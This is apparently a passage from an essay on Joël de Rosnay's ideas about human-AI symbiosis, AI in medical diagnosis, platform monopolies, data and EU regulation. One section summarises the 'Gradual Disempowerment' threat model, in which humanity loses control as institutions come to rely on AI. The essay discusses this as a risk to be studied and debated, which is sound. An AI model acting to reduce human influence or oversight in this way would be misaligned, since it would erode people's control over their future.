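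A doctor who reviews an AI's diagnoses can make the results worse. Suppose an AI diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly, and a doctor reviews every answer. If the doctor corrects a fifth of the 20 mistakes, the team gains 4 correct diagnoses. If the doctor also wrongly overrules a tenth of the 80 correct answers, the team loses 8 and ends with 76. To improve on the AI, the doctor must correct its mistakes at more than 4 times the rate at which they overrule its correct answers. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, the doctor must do so at more than 19 times that rate. Complementarity in diagnosis therefore gets harder to achieve as AI improves, unless the doctor knows something that the AI does not.

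Newer trials are more encouraging for doctors who use AI, though they don't settle whether doctors improve on what the AI does alone. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 physicians to work through written cases with or without GPT-4, a model now several generations old. The physicians had to decide how to manage a patient, which involves weighing risks and preferences as well as naming a disease. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, but about the same as GPT-4 alone. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, contrary to what de Rosnay expected.

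The Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, led by the radiologist Kristina Lång, comes much closer to his picture. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a system in which AI first estimated the risk from each scan. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks to help them. In results from 2025, screening with AI detected 29 percent more cancers and reduced reading work by 44 percent. The final results, published in The Lancet in 2026, showed that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76 without it. The service's rules set how many radiologists read each scan, so no radiologist has to judge case by case when to defer to the machine. A hospital could spend the saved hours on patients or cut its staff.

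De Rosnay's prediction therefore has two parts, and one could prove right without the other. AI clearly helps doctors, and patients may still value human contact however diagnosis changes. But if AI alone diagnoses as well as a doctor and AI together, a doctor who concentrates on the human bond is no longer a diagnostician augmented by AI. The profession might survive but have much less say over medical decisions.

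### Losing influence without a revolt

The same thing could happen to people generally. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI ever rebels. They suggest that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. That need gives ordinary people influence even where their formal rights are weak.

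As AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people, each institution has a reason to rely on it more, and those that hold back lose to competitors. People then have less to withhold, so institutions have less reason to respond to them. These losses can reinforce one another, as when companies enriched by AI use their wealth to shape the law. Each step may look sensible to the people who take it, but the result could be a permanent loss of human influence.

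This objection is harder for de Rosnay to answer than Hawking's, because it starts from the close relationship between people and machines that he recommends. He told Cler that people benefit from symbiosis by "subcontracting" part of their memory and information management to the network, while the Web works thanks to the "human neurons" in it. But that dependence protects people only as long as the network needs them. His robot tax has a similar weakness. It could pay for a displaced worker's pension, but a state funded by taxing machines depends less on its workers' cooperation.

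De Rosnay has left no known reply to this argument, but his writings suggest one. He would probably accept that the danger is real. In *Demain le symbionet* he said that the planetary organism might turn into a Big Brother, or a parasite that destroys humanity, and that people did not yet seem able to regulate complex systems democratically. He called for large international debates, including citizens' associations and developing countries. When Cler pointed out that partners in a strict symbiosis cannot survive apart, he proposed an "optional symbiosis", in which people could unplug at times and live autonomously. He added that the brain needs pauses to learn.

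His latest known remarks on working with AI, from spring 2020, would support the same reply. In *Le Supply Chain Management à l'épreuve de la crise sanitaire mondiale*, the consultant Christophe Dubois Damien asked him whether well-controlled AI could have prevented the coronavirus pandemic. De Rosnay said that he now preferred the term "auxiliary intelligence", because AI is a tool for grasping complexity and has only the meaning people give it. He said it might help to anticipate such events, but that people should first listen to scientists and whistleblowers. This view is more modest than the one he gave Logean three years earlier, when he called robots a new species. On the reconstructed reply, people can rely on AI safely as long as they treat it as an auxiliary, decide together how to use it, and can still disconnect.

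The ability to disconnect is the most useful part of this, and the hardest to keep. One person can put a phone away for a weekend, but a company that gives up AI while its rivals keep it may not survive. People can also lose the skills they need to work without AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the fall. If the AI was the cause, these doctors could still switch it off, but their patients would be worse off than if the centres had never introduced it. Hospitals could preserve the skill by scheduling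 regular colonoscopies without AI, though doctors would then miss some growths that the AI would have caught.

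## Data, digital monopolies and citizen power

In 2006 de Rosnay thought the internet was about to take power away from large companies, but by 2017 he thought it had created companies more powerful than many governments. He called internet users "pronetarians" in both periods, but the word's meaning had almost reversed.

### From rebels to unpaid workers

*La révolte du pronétariat* (de Rosnay and Revelli, 2006) described a new class struggle over information between "infocapitalists" and "pronetarians", a pun on "proletarians" and "net". The infocapitalists, mainly television networks, publishers and record companies, owned the means of producing and distributing copyrighted content, which they kept scarce so that people had to come to them for it. The pronetarians were ordinary users who could compete with the professionals by making and distributing their own articles, music and films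 with cheap digital tools.

The argument relied on the low cost of copying. Someone who shares a recording still has it, unlike someone who gives away a loaf of bread, so any scarcity of recordings has to be imposed. De Rosnay and Revelli's best example was OhmyNews, a South Korean online newspaper. About 40,000 citizen reporters sent it some 200 articles a day, and around 40 professional journalists checked them. De Rosnay and Revelli also praised AgoraVox, a French newspaper on the same model. Cybion, a firm the two men had founded in 1996, owned it, so they had a stake in the movement they were describing.

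The book presents Google, eBay and Yahoo mostly as the users' allies, because they offered free platforms on which pronetarians could develop products and even get rich. To explain the business model, it compares a company that earns 10 cents from each of 10 million people with one that earns 100 euros from each of 10,000. Both have sales of 1 million euros, but de Rosnay and Revelli put the first company's profit margin at nearly 90 percent and the second's at 30 percent at most, because the second has to pay for expensive advertising. They meant this as good news, but it also helps to explain how free services became so profitable and why such a company loses little when one user leaves.

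However, they drew on the free-software advocate Philippe Aigrain to warn of an "economy of capture", in which a company attracts people with a free service and then sells them to advertisers. They placed Google somewhere between this and an economy that respects common goods. Later in the book they called Google an octopus, asked whether it spied on users by recording their searches, and accepted that its dominance might help the infocapitalists win. They also expected privacy to suffer as services became more personalised and phones made people easier to track. De Rosnay's distrust of the platforms in 2017 therefore goes back at least to this 2006 book, although the book was hopeful overall.

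In the joint interview with Hervé Adam, de Rosnay said that the GAFA companies (Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon) "turn us into 'pronetarians'", who work and create value for them. The pronetarian had become much more like Marx's proletarian in his account. His opinion of what users did had changed more than their activity had. In 2006 he and Revelli had admired the volunteers who built thousands of services on top of Google Maps, although Google reserved the right to put advertisements on those services.

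"Work" is too strong a word for looking up a bus route, and users get useful services in return. The word fits better when people write something that a company then sells. In 2024 the discussion site Reddit, whose users write their posts unpaid, agreed to license those posts to Google for training AI, reportedly for 60 million dollars a year.

### Company-states and health data

De Rosnay called the GAFA companies "business-States". He told Adam that they had a foothold everywhere, were uncontrollable, failed to pay tax where they produced, and had more money than some states. The interview was friendly, and nobody asked de Rosnay for evidence. It appeared in The Agility Effect, which is published by VINCI Energies, whose French business Adam ran.

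He told Logean that the companies' market value equalled the total wealth of some countries. This conveys their size, but market value is what investors think a company's future profits are worth, and its managers cannot spend it like a government budget. They also cannot make laws or send in the police. "Uncontrollable" was an exaggeration, since French investigators searched Google's Paris offices in 2016 over its taxes, and in 2019 the company paid nearly 1 billion euros to settle the dispute.

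His most specific charge was that the GAFA companies and Microsoft were building monopolies on people's health data and invading their most intimate privacy. He said that governments were well behind, and that France had spent twenty years trying and failing to introduce an electronic patient record. His example was HealthVault, a Microsoft service for storing medical information. He said it had been launched recently, but Microsoft launched it in 2007 and closed it in 2019. The monopoly he described has not formed in France, which in 2022 began creating a national online health record, Mon espace santé, for everyone who did not object.

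He was also less hostile to these companies than the accusation suggests. In the same interview, he said that Google, Facebook and Amazon gave patients essential information much faster than the medical profession did, and so broke up professional monopolies. He did not say how patients could keep that benefit while escaping the companies' own monopoly.

### How the advantage builds on itself

De Rosnay said that users create value and companies end up with monopolies, but he did not give the steps in between. The economist Joëlle Toledano supplies most of them in Polytechnique Insights' *Have digital giants taken control?* (2025). A search engine or social network is expensive to build, but one more user costs little to serve. Each new user makes a social network more attractive to other people and adds to the company's data. With more data, the company can target advertisements better,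 so advertisers pay more. It can spend that money on improving the service or launching another, which brings in more users. This is positive feedback, like the growing debt in de Rosnay's bank account example, though he did not make that connection in either interview.

Some arithmetic, which is neither de Rosnay's nor Toledano's, shows how hard it is for a rival network to catch up. A network of 1,000 people has 499,500 possible connections between pairs of members, and a network of 100 has 4,950. The smaller network has a tenth of the members but about a hundredth of the possible connections. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since most people care about a few dozen contacts, but anyone who moves alone still leaves those contacts behind.

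The companies' money also influences future technology. Toledano puts the research spending of Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft at 200 billion dollars, compared with 60 billion euros for all public and private research in France. She also cites a Stanford report that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs go into the private sector and 20 percent into universities, compared with 40 percent each ten years earlier. She accepts that newcomers can enter the market, as TikTok did, but notes that Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, still dominate the advertising that funds their next products.

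### Ezratty's objection

Olivier Ezratty, the technology writer who distrusted talk of exponential progress, thought people overrated the role of data. In *Les GAFA, les entreprises et les données de l’IA*, published by Opinions Libres in July 2019, he accepted that the platforms were powerful but called the fear that they would dominate every industry through AI largely unfounded. Their data came mostly from consumers and were useful mainly for advertising. Even there he was unimpressed, because people kept seeing advertisements for things they had already bought. Banks, insurers and factories held their own data, and in France the health insurance system held treatment records and hospitals held medical files. The platforms had enormous computing power, but they rented it out to other companies.

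He also pointed out that a lot of data does not guarantee a good prediction. From 2008 to 2015, Google tried to detect flu epidemics from people's searches faster than the American health authorities could, but it completely missed the 2013 season.

Ezratty had the stronger argument about monopoly in health data. But a company can invade someone's privacy without a monopoly or even a medical file. Ezratty himself noted that water meter readings can reveal how many people live in a home and hint at some illnesses. A company can also become hard to replace by storing data it does not own. France chose Microsoft's cloud to host its Health Data Hub, which it set up in 2019 to give researchers access to medical data.

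Ezratty described a field in which developers trained a separate model for each task, on data collected for that purpose. Today's large language models learn mainly from text, much of it from the public web, and can then do many different tasks. This helped newcomers such as OpenAI and Anthropic reach the front of the field without owning a search engine or a social network, which supports his view that the platforms' private data would not decide who led it. But OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computing power, and Anthropic relied on Amazon and Google. Renting out computing power, which Ezratty took as a sign of openness, gave the platforms a new kind of influence.

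Open-weight models have weakened that influence somewhat. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that the computing for the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about 5.6 million dollars, not counting earlier research and experiments. The best open-weight models are now only months behind the strongest closed ones.

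Using AI has also become much cheaper. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2025, the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard test fell from 20 dollars to 7 cents per million tokens (short pieces of text) in about two years. But training the most advanced models has become far more expensive. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost had multiplied by 2.4 each year since 2016, or about eighty times over five years.

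A hospital can run a capable model on its own computers and keep its patients' data there, but very few organisations can afford the computing power to build the best models. De Rosnay's fear of monopoly fits this concentration of computing power better than it fits health data. His known statements about the platforms all predate ChatGPT, so he was not talking about today's AI companies.

### Boycotts and regulators

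De Rosnay thought that people could try to counter the expansion of the GAFA companies but not stop it. He considered states powerless against them and put his hopes in "citizen co-regulation", in which people connected by networks coordinate to oppose the monopolies. He told Adam that a "cyber boycott" was "undoubtedly an effective instrument", though he had just said that nobody could yet properly measure the impact of mass mobilisation. He told Logean that such campaigns had already worked against some companies, but named none.

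*La révolte du pronétariat* had made a more detailed proposal for dealing with illegal content such as racist websites through co-regulation, partly from above and partly from below. Users would report such content to an independent international body made up of governments, companies and civil society. More generally, elected governments would set the main rules. De Rosnay and Revelli thought citizens might not be ready for co-regulation, and warned that connected crowds can spread false rumours or turn on people who ask questions. By 2017 de Rosnay said much less about what governments should contribute.

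A good test of boycotts had taken place two months before de Rosnay spoke to Logean. In January 2017 people accused Uber of trying to profit from a taxi drivers' protest against President Trump's travel ban, and the hashtag #DeleteUber spread on social media. Before its 2019 share offering, Uber told investors that hundreds of thousands of customers had stopped using it within days. The boycott led its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, to leave Trump's business advisory council within a week, but it did not stop the company from growing. Uber's total bookings rose from about 19 billion dollars in 2016 to 34 billion in 2017.

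Uber's customers also had an easy choice, since in many American cities they could switch to its rival Lyft. But leaving a social network means leaving the people on it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues ran experiments with American college students who used TikTok and Instagram. On average, students wanted 59 dollars to give up TikTok for four weeks while others stayed on it, yet they would have paid 28 dollars for everyone, themselves included, to leave. For Instagram the figures were 47 and 10 dollars. This supports de Rosnay's belief that people can do together what they would not do alone. It also shows why a boycott of a social network is hard to start, because the first people to leave lose the most.

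Governments have achieved more than he expected. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, whose main obligations took effect in March 2024, forbids the largest platforms, among other things, to combine personal data from different services without the user's consent. This rule acts directly on the loop Toledano describes. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple 500 million euros under the Act for preventing app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. It also fined Meta 200 million euros for making users choose between paying and letting it combine their data for advertising.

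Meta's fine was less than 0.2 percent of its annual revenue, though the law allows up to 10 percent. The change in Meta's conduct mattered more. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would let European users share less data and see advertisements that are less personalised, without paying. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must share search data with competitors, including whether AI chatbots qualify to receive it.

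The AI Act offers less evidence so far. Its obligations for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them with fines only from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk uses of AI. The act is mainly about safety and rights and does little about market power.

The platforms can also fight back. When Australia prepared a law in 2021 to make Google and Facebook pay for news, Facebook blocked news for its Australian users, along with government pages that people relied on for emergency information. Toledano points out that the ministries had come to depend on Facebook to reach the public. Australia passed the law only after changing it in ways the companies found easier to accept.

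States can act, but they often need citizens to alert them to the problem. Consumer and privacy groups filed complaints in 2023 about Meta making users choose between paying and being tracked, well before the fine. De Rosnay and Revelli proposed a similar division of labour in 2006, and it has a better record than the boycotts de Rosnay preferred in 2017.

### A collective intelligence on rented ground

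De Rosnay told Logean that humanity's future lay in an organised collectivity "made possible by social networks, blogs and other sharing platforms". The largest social networks belonged to the companies he accused of exploiting their users, so hyperhumanism would depend on them.

The conflict was already visible in 2006, when de Rosnay and Revelli described a screen at Google that displayed searches from around the world as people typed them. They first worried that Google was using such information to spy on people. A page or two later, a similar display showing where searches came from made them wonder whether the cybiont, de Rosnay's planetary organism, was taking shape. They saw in the same data both possible surveillance by Google and a possible collective consciousness of humanity.

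Another of their examples raises the question of who directs a collective. In an American stadium, 10,000 people each received a paddle, red on one side and green on the other, which appeared as a coloured dot on a giant screen. With no leader, the spectators learned to play a kind of table tennis on the screen by turning their paddles, and to stop a spinning cube on its blue face in less than a minute. This was a fine demonstration of collaborative intelligence, as De Rosnay and Revelli say, but the organisers chose the games and owned the screen. The companies that run social networks have similar control, and they also use ranking systems to select which messages each person sees, usually to increase advertising revenue.

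De Rosnay could rightly reply that people can use a company's network against the company, citing the Uber campaign that spread on Twitter. But Uber did not own Twitter, whereas a boycott of Facebook organised on Facebook would depend on Facebook to carry the message.

A better reply is that collective intelligence needs networks, but GAFA need not own them. The 2006 book describes many alternatives, including free software, neighbourhood wireless networks and Wikipedia, which a non-profit foundation runs. Wikipedia is still one of the most visited sites in the world, so large-scale cooperation without advertising is possible. Building a rival social network is much harder, because people want to be where their friends already are.

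One way round this is to let people leave without losing their contacts. The Digital Markets Act requires Meta's WhatsApp to let competing messaging services connect to it on request. A person could then move to a service run by a cooperative and still write to friends who stayed behind, provided the new service had connected to WhatsApp. This would make boycotts easier and give de Rosnay's connected citizens somewhere else to meet. But it also depends on regulators enforcing the law, and he had largely given up on them doing so.
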